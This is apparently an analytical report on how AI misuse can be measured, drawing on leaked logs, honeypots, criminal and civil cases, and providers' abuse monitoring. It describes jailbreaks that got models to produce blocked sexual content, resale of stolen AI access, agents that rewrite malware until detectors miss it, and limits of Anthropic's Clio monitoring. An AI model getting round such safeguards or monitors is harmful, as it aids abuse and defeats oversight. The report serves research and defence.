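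The strongest evidence that requests for sexual images of children produced such images comes from outside the leaks. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed. Its *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* describes 17 reports from one chatbot site between 1 June and 7 August 2025, all of which analysts confirmed contained AI-generated CSAM. Data embedded in the images showed that explicit prompts had produced them, so they did not result from innocent requests. Sixteen of the 17 were in Category C, the least severe of the three categories in British law. The IWF set out to find illegal images, so its 17 reports do not show what proportion of the site's output was illegal.

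### Two busy model servers

UpGuard's study is small, but its method is the most transparent of these cases. Of the 117 llama.cpp servers that revealed their prompts, 50 showed the same standard test question about physics and 44 showed no prompt at all. A few others held test material such as public documents. Only three had long prompts that suggested regular use, and all three were running erotic role-play.

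Two of the three servers received new prompts frequently. UpGuard read the prompts once a minute for 24 hours and had 952 messages after removing duplicates. The true number may be higher, because UpGuard would have missed any prompt that appeared and disappeared between readings. A copy of WIRED's article in the AI Incident Database rounds the count to around 1,000 and mentions prompts in five languages, so the servers probably had several users.

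To count the stories, UpGuard grouped messages by their first 100 characters, which usually contain the instructions for a scenario. It found 108 scenarios, five of which involved fictional children in sexual situations. That is

$$\frac{5}{108} \approx 4.6\%$$

of scenarios, but the share of messages could be very different. The longest scenario had 150 messages, and UpGuard doesn't report how long the five were. They could account for as few as five of the 952 messages or as many as about 750, which is anywhere from 0.5% to 79%. The share of users is unknown too, since one person could have written all five scenarios.

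UpGuard describes this material as AI-generated CSAM but notes that no real children were involved and that it may not be illegal. The material was text, and nothing in it indicates that the users planned to harm a child. It shows that people were running such role-play on private servers, where no provider could have detected it. WIRED reports that nobody could identify the websites or services behind the prompts.

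Two of the 117 servers supplied all 952 messages, so the result also depends heavily on which servers were busy that day. People who leave a debugging function open to the internet are probably not typical of those who run their own models.

### A general-purpose app

Chat & Ask AI would be a better guide to ordinary use, because people did not choose it for sexual content. Its maker claims more than 50 million users, and the app passes their questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. A security researcher who goes by Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and analysed a million messages from 60,000 users. The database held each user's complete chat history, with times and the model used.

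The examples 404 Media describes include questions about suicide, a request for instructions to make an illegal drug, and questions about hacking various apps. A person asking about suicide is in distress and needs help, so it would be a mistake to count such questions as misuse. Someone who asks how a drug is made may be curious, and someone trying to get into an app may have forgotten a password. With complete histories, an analyst could often tell which explanation was more likely by reading what the person asked before and after.

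A million messages is also enough to measure rare behaviour. Something that occurs once in 10,000 messages would appear about 100 times. But the sample may not represent the whole database. On average, users in the database had at most

$$\frac{300{,}000{,}000}{25{,}000{,}000} = 12$$

messages each, while those in the sample had nearly 17. Harry may have picked up heavier users than average, or the published figures may be too rounded for a precise comparison. If heavy users ask about different things, a rate from the sample would not apply to everyone.

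OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably saw these messages as traffic from one business customer, so their own records would contain little information about the individuals behind them. A user whom one provider refused could choose another provider's model from the same menu.

A keyword search for misuse in a leak as broad as the 302.ai exposure would flag legitimate sexual language along with genuine abuse. The exposed data included customer-support logs about sex dolls, according to Tech Times UK.

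### Conversations that people chose to share

Studies of public share links are far more reassuring. *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds* (Aharon) describes the AI security firm Knostic's study of 13,455 conversations that people had posted through tools such as ShareGPT. The researchers found no policy violation in 99.06% of them. The other 0.94%, about 126 conversations, contained sensitive material, most of it mild or academic. Only one conversation included a successful jailbreak, in which a user tricks the model into ignoring its rules. About 80% of the conversations concerned education or self-improvement.

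Aharon, a psychologist, attributes this partly to how people present themselves when others may be watching, and cautions that private conversations could look different. People share chats because they are useful, funny or impressive, but someone who has made a sexual image of a colleague has good reason not to create a public link to it.

In *Chatbot Confessions*, a peer-reviewed 2026 study, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues used a much larger set of shared links to measure what people reveal about themselves. In August 2025 they collected 102,627 conversations from search indexes and web archives, and successfully analysed 100,342. They deleted the AI's replies, replaced recognisable details such as phone numbers with placeholders, and used a language model on their own machine to find other personal information. It found private disclosures in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1% of those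 analysed.

The share was 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot. Since 87% of the conversations came from ChatGPT, the overall figure mostly reflects that service. The classifier agreed with expert labels only 77.5% of the time, so it could easily misstate a share as small as 8%.

Disclosure is not misuse, so such figures do not measure safety in general, though some people quote them as if they did. A user who pastes a home address into a chat and shares the link has made a mistake that could hurt only themselves, or perhaps their family. The study has no category for requests to harm others, and its data lack the AI's replies, so they could not show whether a model had complied with such a request. Knostic's 0.94% and this study's 8.1% therefore measure different things and can both be correct.

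#### Why the two pictures differ

The gap between Muah.ai and ShareGPT doesn't require any dispute about the facts. Let $p$ be the share of all AI conversations that involve misuse, and suppose that such a conversation is $r$ times as likely as any other to end up in a particular collection. The share of misuse in that collection is then

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)}.$$

The same population can produce a low share of misuse in one collection and a high share in another. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of all conversations involve misuse. If people are a tenth as likely to share those conversations as other conversations, $r$ is 0.1 and misuse makes up 0.2% of the shared collection. If misuse is 30 times as likely as other use to happen on a site advertised as uncensored, it makes up 38% of the conversations there.

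Leaked logs from uncensored sites and conversations shared on ShareGPT are selected at different points. Users of an uncensored site select themselves when they choose it, many because other services refuse their requests, and a leak then captures nearly everything they wrote. ShareGPT users had ordinary conversations first and decided afterwards which ones to publish. If the model's safeguards worked, refused requests are also underrepresented, because a conversation that ends in a refusal is seldom worth sharing.

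A third kind of collection shows that how researchers recruit people affects what the logs contain, even when the model is the same. WildChat contains a million ChatGPT conversations from people who let researchers use them in exchange for free, anonymous access. Mollaeefar and colleagues note that it contains disproportionately many toxic conversations, because anonymity and the lack of restrictions attracted a particular group of users. Conversations collected with consent can therefore still be toxic and unrepresentative.

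### Honeypots for stolen access

Researchers can build a honeypot instead of waiting for a leak. A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts intruders and records what they do. Because researchers design the system, they know what it logs and for how long, which they rarely know about a breached service.

The security firm Permiso set up a decoy account in 2024 after thieves had used its clients' accounts on Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform that provides access to AI models. Bedrock's logs leave out prompts and replies by default, and none of the victims had turned on full logging, so they could see that somebody had used the models but not what for (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024).

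Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes an experiment that began in June 2024. The team turned on full logging and put an access key in a public file on GitHub, imitating the mistake that had exposed its clients. Strangers tried the key within minutes. Over the next six weeks, visitors from 12 networks probed the account, and on 5 August one of them began sending thousands of requests. AWS cut off access about 35 hours later. Over two days, the models answered more than 75,000 requests, almost all of them sexual role-play. A small percentage involved the sexual exploitation of children.

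The honeypot recorded replies as well as prompts, so it shows whether the models produced the requested content, which the Muah.ai data does not. The most heavily used models were Anthropic's. After senders used well-known jailbreaks, these models produced content that their safeguards should have blocked. Mainstream models could therefore supply this market too, at least in 2024.

Nearly all of the 75,000 requests came from a single IP address, and Permiso concluded that a role-play service was passing its customers' messages through the stolen account. The requests are therefore a sample from one service, with an unknown number of customers. Those customers may not have known that the access was stolen, so stealing it and writing the prompts were different kinds of misuse. Permiso tried to identify the service through the characters' names and found almost all of those it checked on one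 public role-play site. It rightly calls this link circumstantial, because users can copy a character from one service to another.

The logging also affected which thieves used the honeypot's key. Permiso found that a popular program for sharing stolen keys checks whether prompt logging is on and, by default, will not use a key if it is. The honeypot could therefore have caught only thieves who used other software or had changed that setting, and thieves who avoid logged keys might serve different customers.

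A larger honeypot study, *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), recorded almost no role-play. The researchers set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, another program for running open models, and left them online for 84 days. They logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 IP addresses. About 79% were only queries about which models or software version the server had. Most of the 56,063 requests to use a model were trivial tests, such as sums or instructions to repeat a word. The researchers classified only 19 prompts, about 0.03%, as toxic.

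The decoy's design explains much of the difference. The team's decoy, Ollure, had no language model. It could do arithmetic and repeat words, but gave stock answers to anything else. Several visitors tested whether the server remembered a word from earlier in the conversation. A person or program looking for a working chatbot would soon have moved on. Permiso gave intruders a real model and saw what they did with it, while Elzer and colleagues mainly observed how strangers find and test a server before deciding whether to use it.

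Some visitors seemed to want models without safeguards. Ollure recorded 501 attempts to download "abliterated" models, the altered kind that a member of The Gentlemen had recommended. Another 172 requests told the model to pose as a more capable one. A reseller might do this to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, but the logs do not show who sent the requests or why.

Researchers would have to connect a working model to learn what such visitors would do next. Strangers could then use it for free, and if some asked for sexual content about children, as some did in Permiso's experiment, the researchers' system might produce it.

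## Seized devices and records obtained by courts

Criminal cases connect AI records to a known person and sometimes to a verdict, which leaks and honeypots rarely do. In the best-documented cases about sexual images, AI let people make material they could hardly have made otherwise, while in the cases about violence, chatbots mostly recorded what suspects were thinking. These cases can't show how common misuse is, because police search people they already suspect. A civil lawsuit might give a better picture of that, because in 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chats for reasons unrelated to crime.

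### From a tip to a charge

*United States v. Anderegg* follows the usual path. According to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024), an Instagram user sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a 15-year-old boy in October 2023. Instagram reported the account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house for such reports, which alerted police in Wisconsin. The police obtained the account's messages with a warrant, and Instagram's records led them to the home of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. They searched the house in February 2024 and seized a laptop and two phones.

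The laptop held Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers, and more than 13,000 generated images. Prosecutors say that "hundreds—if not thousands" of these were sexual images of children, so the share could be anywhere from a few per cent to well over half. They also found explicit prompts and "negative" prompts, which tell a model what to leave out. Prompts like these help establish intent.

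A stolen database might have contained the same prompts and images, but not the messages in which Anderegg allegedly explained to the boy how he made the images, or the record of an earlier police search of his house. But prosecutors wrote the brief to persuade a judge to keep Anderegg in jail until trial, and they picked their evidence for that purpose. They don't quote any prompts or describe the rest of the 13,000 images.

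They also write that police caught Anderegg only because Instagram detected messages he had sent on a single day. Police would have had no reason to search the laptop of someone who made the same images and showed them to nobody. Chance played an even larger part in other cases. The US Department of Justice's *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography* describes an Alaskan man who contacted police to report somebody else's sexual interest in children and was himself imprisoned, partly for images he had made with AI. Case files therefore over-represent people who share their images or otherwise draw attention to themselves.

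The law also determines which cases become convictions. A district court dismissed the charge that Anderegg had possessed the images, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). The judges held that the US Constitution protects possessing AI-generated CSAM at home if it depicts no particular child, according to PACT's *Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*. The appeal did not concern the charges of producing and distributing the images or of sending them to a minor, and the court did not decide whether the prosecutors' account of the laptop is true.

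### What police count

Danish courts reached the opposite result on similar material. Retten i Randers' *AM2025.06.12V* (2025) contains the judgments of the district court in Randers and the appeals court. The defendant had used AI to make realistic images of child abuse and sold some by subscription. He admitted the facts but argued that the law did not cover images of children who don't exist. Both courts held that it covers any image that looks like a photograph. The appeals court raised his sentence from 15 months, 12 of them suspended, to 18 months with none suspended.

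The same conduct at home can thus lead to a conviction in Denmark and a dismissed charge in the United States, so differences in the number of convictions would reflect the two countries' laws more than how their people behave.

Police counted 36,209 images in the Danish case, 113 of them in the most serious category. The officer who sorted them removed any that looked obviously artificial, such as people with three or four arms, but kept duplicates because an earlier ruling had established that they make no difference to the sentence. These rules make sense for a court, but the total would mislead a researcher because it leaves out many of the model's failures, counts some images more than once and does not show how many prompts the man wrote. The officer also could not establish how many images customers had downloaded, because the man had shared them through an online storage area. Anyone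 who studies police files on AI-generated CSAM would have to recount the material using their own rules.

In this case about AI images, the district court quoted four messages the defendant had sent to other people as evidence of his intent, but none of his prompts. In one message he wrote, "in 12 months i'm in jail anyway so".

The man ran a computer-graphics business, but he could not have made tens of thousands of photorealistic images by hand in a few months. AI clearly extended what he could do. He also depended on the work of others. A police witness had tried to make pornographic images with a model that was not trained on any, and failed. The district court found no proof that the defendant's models had been trained on real abuse images, and gave him a lighter sentence largely for that reason.

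Official statements can be less careful on this point. In COPFS's *Paisley man made child abuse images using Artificial Intelligence app*, Scottish prosecutors describe an app that drew on a "digital library" of hundreds of real abuse pictures. Image generators don't normally look up pictures as they run, so the prosecutors probably meant the training images. The man had pleaded guilty, which usually means no expert has to defend such a description in court.

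#### Operation Cumberland

The largest police action of this kind began in November 2024, when Danish police arrested a man for running a platform that distributed AI-generated CSAM. Police in other countries then went after its users. The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* gives Europol's figures of 273 suspects, 25 arrests, 33 house searches and 173 seized devices.

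Those 273 people may have bought the images without using AI themselves. The Australian Federal Police's *Operation Cumberland* (2025) describes them as alleged subscribers, and the two Australians arrested were charged with possessing or accessing abuse material, not making it. According to the Council of Europe's *Operation “Cumberland”, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, police identified a suspect in Bosnia and Herzegovina through his access to the platform and his PayPal payments. Cumberland is therefore good evidence that people pay for such images, but weak evidence of how many people make them.

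The Randers defendant also sold subscriptions, but the judgments do not connect him to Operation Cumberland. He was charged over images he held in November 2023, a year before the Cumberland arrest. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports that Europol said the lack of national laws had made Cumberland "exceptionally challenging".

Prison sentences are a poor guide to the harm done with AI, because most of these offenders also committed crimes that didn't involve it. Hugh Nelson, who used AI to make abuse images on commission, was sentenced to 18 years in Britain. ABC News' *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI* reports that he had also admitted encouraging the rape of a child. A man in North Carolina received 78 months for a collection that was only partly AI-generated, according to the US Department of Justice's *Charlotte Man Sentenced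 To 6 ½ Years*.

### Chatbot histories in cases of violence

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Police recovered his ChatGPT history from one of two iPhones, according to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion*. Because he died, there was no trial, and no defence lawyer challenged the police account of how ChatGPT had helped him.

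Sheriff Kevin McMahill said the Las Vegas Cybertruck blast was the first incident he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings. Both statements could be true, since a chatbot can save somebody time by collecting public facts.

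The questions police disclosed suggest that ChatGPT gave Livelsberger little help. He asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* counts at least 17 plainly worded prompts within about an hour. A search engine could probably have answered most of them, and a soldier with his training may have needed less help than other people. The chat history is strong evidence that he planned the explosion, but it doesn't show that he would have failed without ChatGPT.

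A reporter for the Las Vegas Review-Journal asked ChatGPT the same questions, but a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, so the test could not establish what Livelsberger had read. The full log would show this, but police released only selected prompts. The Defense Department then classified his manifesto, which ended the local investigation.

#### The Palisades Fire

Prosecutors say that Jonathan Rinderknecht lit a fire in Los Angeles on the same day, and that it smouldered underground for a week before it became the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors used his ChatGPT logs to argue about motive and guilt, but nobody alleges that ChatGPT helped him start a fire.

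Months before the fire, the suspect had asked ChatGPT for pictures of a burning city. Jurors heard that ChatGPT objected to the violence in some of these requests and that he swore at it, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). The objections could not have prevented an arson, because setting a fire does not require a picture. He had also asked why he was so angry all the time, TechSpot (2026) reports. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026) summarises an agent's testimony that, shortly after police served a search warrant, he asked how to delete all his video messages from iCloud.

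In the most disputed prompt, sent after he had called 911 to report the fire, the defendant asked whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes. Levenson reports in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* that prosecutors see this as an attempt to create an innocent explanation. A man who had dropped a cigarette, or who feared that others would blame him, might have typed the same words. The defendant's lawyer, Steve Haney, told CNN that the logs are "neither a confession nor a crime scene".

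People who confide in a chatbot for months will probably write something that fits a prosecutor's theory, so the selection of prompts matters a lot. Claims Journal (2026) reports that ten of the 12 jurors favoured acquittal in June 2026 and that the judge set a retrial for 19 October. The vote doesn't show what the jurors thought of the chats, because the case also relied on phone location data, camera footage and witnesses.

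#### Two Florida investigations

Florida prosecutors allege that, days before two university students disappeared in April 2026, a roommate of one of them asked ChatGPT what happens to a person put in a garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster. ChatGPT answered that this sounded dangerous, and he then asked, "How would they find out". ChatGPT gives no help in these excerpts, which Levenson takes from a prosecution affidavit. The excerpts matter to prosecutors because of their timing, as a web search would.

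In another case, investigators are more interested in ChatGPT's replies. Florida's attorney general alleges that ChatGPT gave "significant advice" to the man suspected of a mass shooting at Florida State University, and has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. The office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* cites a law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be treated as having committed it. If the case reaches court, prosecutors will presumably have to show what the advice contributed, which would bring a criminal trial unusually close to the question of uplift.

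### Warrants to providers

A provider's records can help solve a crime that had nothing to do with AI. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known US warrant for ChatGPT data. The administrator of several dark-web sites for CSAM told an undercover agent in a chat that he or she used ChatGPT, and shared some prompts and replies. The government then obtained a warrant for the account that contained those exchanges. OpenAI handed over a spreadsheet, and the government has arrested a suspect. *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), from the law firm Winston & Strawn, names the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*.

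The prompts seem to have had no connection with the alleged crimes, as Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* points out. Investigators may not have needed them to find the suspect. Red Hot Cyber's *What you write on ChatGPT is evidence* (2025), a second-hand account, reports that they identified him from details he had given the agent. A researcher who counted every prosecution with ChatGPT records in the file as AI misuse would wrongly include this one.

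An FBI warrant from January 2026 produced records that do concern misuse. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes a man accused of a long campaign of harassment against the husband of a woman he exercised with. The FBI says he used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife, and to write a complaint that went to the husband's employer. If so, he used AI to make videos he would have struggled to make otherwise, though he could have written the complaint himself. The prompt Court Watch quotes describes a woman's appearance without naming her, so the link to the wife depends on the resemblance and the rest of the evidence. He is also accused of making threats and false emergency calls, which he could have done without AI.

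*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that US law requires a warrant for both prompts and replies. OpenAI's policy is to insist on one. To get a warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that they have probable cause, so they usually have other evidence against a person before they read any prompts. They also rarely ask for user data. OpenAI received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half, and its service had some 800 million weekly users by late 2025.

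Police could also start from a prompt and ask a provider to identify everyone who typed it. The Maine warrant sought only one account, but OpenAI's ability to find it suggests that a wider search is possible. Google's experience with location warrants suggests how quickly such requests can grow. Warrants for data on everyone who had been near a given place came to make up more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until it changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. Searches by prompt would put novelists, students and worried relatives in police files along with offenders.

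| Case | Accusation | AI records | Outcome | What AI added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderegg | Making, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, sending them to a minor | Prompts and images on a laptop | Possession charge dismissed, no finding on the facts | The images |
| Randers | Making, possessing and distributing CSAM | Images on devices | Conviction, 18 months | The images |
| Las Vegas | None, as the attacker died | ChatGPT history on a phone | No trial | Public information, perhaps some time saved |
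| Palisades | Arson | ChatGPT history | Hung jury, retrial set | Nothing towards the fire |
| Florida students | Two murders | ChatGPT questions | Charges filed | No help in the published excerpts |
| Hoehner | Running CSAM sites | ChatGPT account data | Arrest | No known role in the crime |
| Grok harassment | Harassment and threats | Grok prompts | Allegations in an affidavit | Videos, text of a complaint |

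### What civil courts can obtain

Companies can sue operators without waiting for the police. In December 2024 Microsoft brought a case in a federal court in Virginia against a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that members used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and resold the access. It also alleges that buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The court let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged developers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

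This resembles the trade in stolen access that Permiso's honeypot recorded, except that here people are named. Their involvement is still only alleged, and Microsoft is the victim, the accuser and the keeper of the logs. Defendants who live abroad may never appear, and a court can then rule without anyone having challenged Microsoft's reading of its own records.

The most promising records for measuring misuse come from a copyright lawsuit. Newspapers suing OpenAI wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 20 million anonymised chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Anderson Kill's *OpenAI’s Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that the chats come from the consumer version of ChatGPT and date from December 2022 to November 2024.

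Criminal files leave out the ordinary chats that a rate needs as its denominator, but a random sample would include them. Suppose OpenAI drew the 20 million at random and one chat in 10,000 involves misuse. The sample would contain about 2,000 such chats. With $p$ for the share and $n$ for the number of chats, the standard error of the estimate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9999}{20{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0000022,$$

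or about 2% of the share itself. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because one person can contribute many chats.

Finding the 2,000 would be harder than sampling them, because 20 million chats are too many to read and researchers would need a classifier. If it wrongly flagged one innocent chat in 1,000, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms, ten for every real case. Researchers could correct for this by having people read random samples of the flagged and unflagged chats. It would be harder to correct for chats that users deleted before the sampling, and people with something to hide may delete more.

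Anonymised chats also don't identify the person or record what that person did next, which is what makes criminal files valuable. The period covered ends in November 2024, before the agent-driven break-ins of 2026.

The newspapers' lawyers are looking for copied articles, and a protective order restricts what anyone can do with the chats. OpenAI opposed even this limited access in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a court had earlier in the same dispute made the company keep consumer chats indefinitely, an obligation that ended on 26 September 2025. Courts can therefore preserve logs that would otherwise be deleted, as well as give litigants access to existing ones. A plaintiff in a case about misuse could ask for a similar sample and have an expert count the harmful chats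 under the court's supervision, without publishing any of them.

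## What AI companies report from their own abuse monitoring

AI companies can see how people misuse their models without a leak or a court order. They monitor accounts for abuse, ban some of them and publish some of the cases they investigate. They can often connect many accounts to one operator, which outsiders can seldom do. But their reports are poor evidence of how common misuse is, because the companies choose which cases to publish and release few totals to compare them with.

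### From account activity to public report

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, an investigation can start with an automatic flag, a tip from another company or public information that an investigator finds. The flags come from classifiers, programs that label conversations acceptable or suspicious. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers are versions of Claude, each prompted or trained to recognise one kind of violation, and that several can check the same conversation. Images that users upload also go through hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with those of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

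Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same operator. A single request for search-engine keywords means little, but the same request from dozens of accounts suggests that one person or program controls them all. Staff read the flagged conversations to work out what the operator was doing and, if the evidence allows, who it was. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to adjust the safeguards, and may pass details to governments and other companies. The company then decides whether to publish the case.

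Very few bans lead to a published account. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In the second half of 2025 alone, Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons, so the study covers less than

$$\frac{832}{1{,}450{,}000} \approx 0.06\%$$

of the bans in its period. Guru and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, chose accounts whose records were detailed enough for them to classify the attackers' techniques. An agent that runs commands leaves a fuller record than a person who asks a few questions, which may be one reason why 80% of the chosen accounts had misused Claude Code.

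### Analysing chats without reading them

No company has enough staff to read millions of conversations a day, and users would object to staff reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to address both problems, which uses AI models to find patterns in conversations and shows analysts only the patterns.

Clio begins by having a model summarise each conversation without names or other private details. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then sorts the embeddings into clusters with a standard method called k-means, which looks for the cluster centres $\mu$ that minimise

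$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$ and $c(i)$ is the cluster it belongs to. In other words, each summary should lie as close as possible to the centre of its group. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model writes a description of each one that remains, again leaving out private details. Finally, another model audits the descriptions and removes those that could identify a person or a small group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how private information might be extracted from Clio, explains that the auditor grades descriptions from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for general details only. It gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size.

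In Anthropic's own tests of Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had it sort 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. When they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, none of the resulting clusters contained private information. They acknowledge that they can't easily give a mathematical guarantee of privacy for a system that produces free text.

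Clio's size thresholds protect privacy but make its published results less useful for studying misuse. In a sample of a million conversations, a minimum of 50 can hide any activity that makes up less than 0.005% of the total. The minimum number of accounts would also hide an attacker who used one account for thousands of conversations. A published chart could therefore be accurate and still omit a serious break-in.

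Anthropic switches off the thresholds and the audit when it uses Clio to look for abuse, and lets a few authorised staff link the results to accounts. In this mode Clio found a group of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. Clio also found accounts using an identical, complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Staff reviewed each suspicious cluster before banning anyone.

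Even without thresholds, Clio works by finding similar conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't follow an operator who splits a job between several companies' models. Anthropic can't publish the full results from the version that is best at finding abuse, because those results can identify people.

### What the companies have published

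#### Anthropic

Anthropic's reports show a shift from using AI as an assistant to having it do the work. Many of the cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report involved fraud, including a chatbot for romance scams, an online shop for stolen payment cards, and an operator who used Claude to go through data from password-stealing malware and build profiles of the victims.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group ran Claude Code on a machine with ordinary security-testing tools and connected them so that Claude could operate them itself. Guru and colleagues write that Claude scanned the targets, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys, used them to move through the victim's cloud systems, and decided for itself what to probe next. A person directed the final download of the stolen data. The campaign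 compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that this way of working had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. The report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. One Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite the malware until the products no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority.

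Another case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The attackers also stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. As with the stolen Claude installation in the OALABS case, the provider's records would at first have linked this activity to the victim.

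Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, and writes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is an investigator's judgement, like Sela's estimate for Aurora. Anthropic's evidence about speed is more direct. One affiliate, using agents for nearly all the work, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, which few people could do by hand.

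Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. This finding covers only the activity Anthropic detected. The safeguards may well explain it, but attackers may also have had less access to those models or less need for them.

Guru and colleagues came closer to statistics by giving each of the 832 accounts in their study a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a chosen subset of banned accounts can't establish that.

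About 560 of the 832 attackers (67%) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a victim's network. In the leaked session logs from the Aurora case, by contrast, the agents spent most of their time inside networks. The two sources cover different groups, since security firms write about servers used to attack real victims, while an AI provider also bans people who never get that far.

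The study found a correlation of only 0.28 between attackers' technical skill and the rest of their risk score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation ($0.28^2 \approx 0.08$). This doesn't refute Cisco Talos's claim that an operator's skill largely determines the results, because the score measures risk rather than success, and Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools. The weak correlation does suggest that a provider shouldn't ignore an account just because its owner seems inexperienced.

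#### OpenAI

OpenAI has published reports of this kind since early 2024, many of them about covert propaganda. LLMBase's *OpenAI October 2025 Threat Intelligence Report Disrupts 40+ Malicious AI Networks* (2025) says the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. A network could be anything from a handful of accounts to hundreds.

At that stage, attackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors, and a Russian propaganda operation that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) covers a content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar, and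 *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) covers Chinese accounts that tried to influence American debates over AI. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of pro-Russian accounts linked to a supposed Israeli think tank that used real researchers' names (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026).

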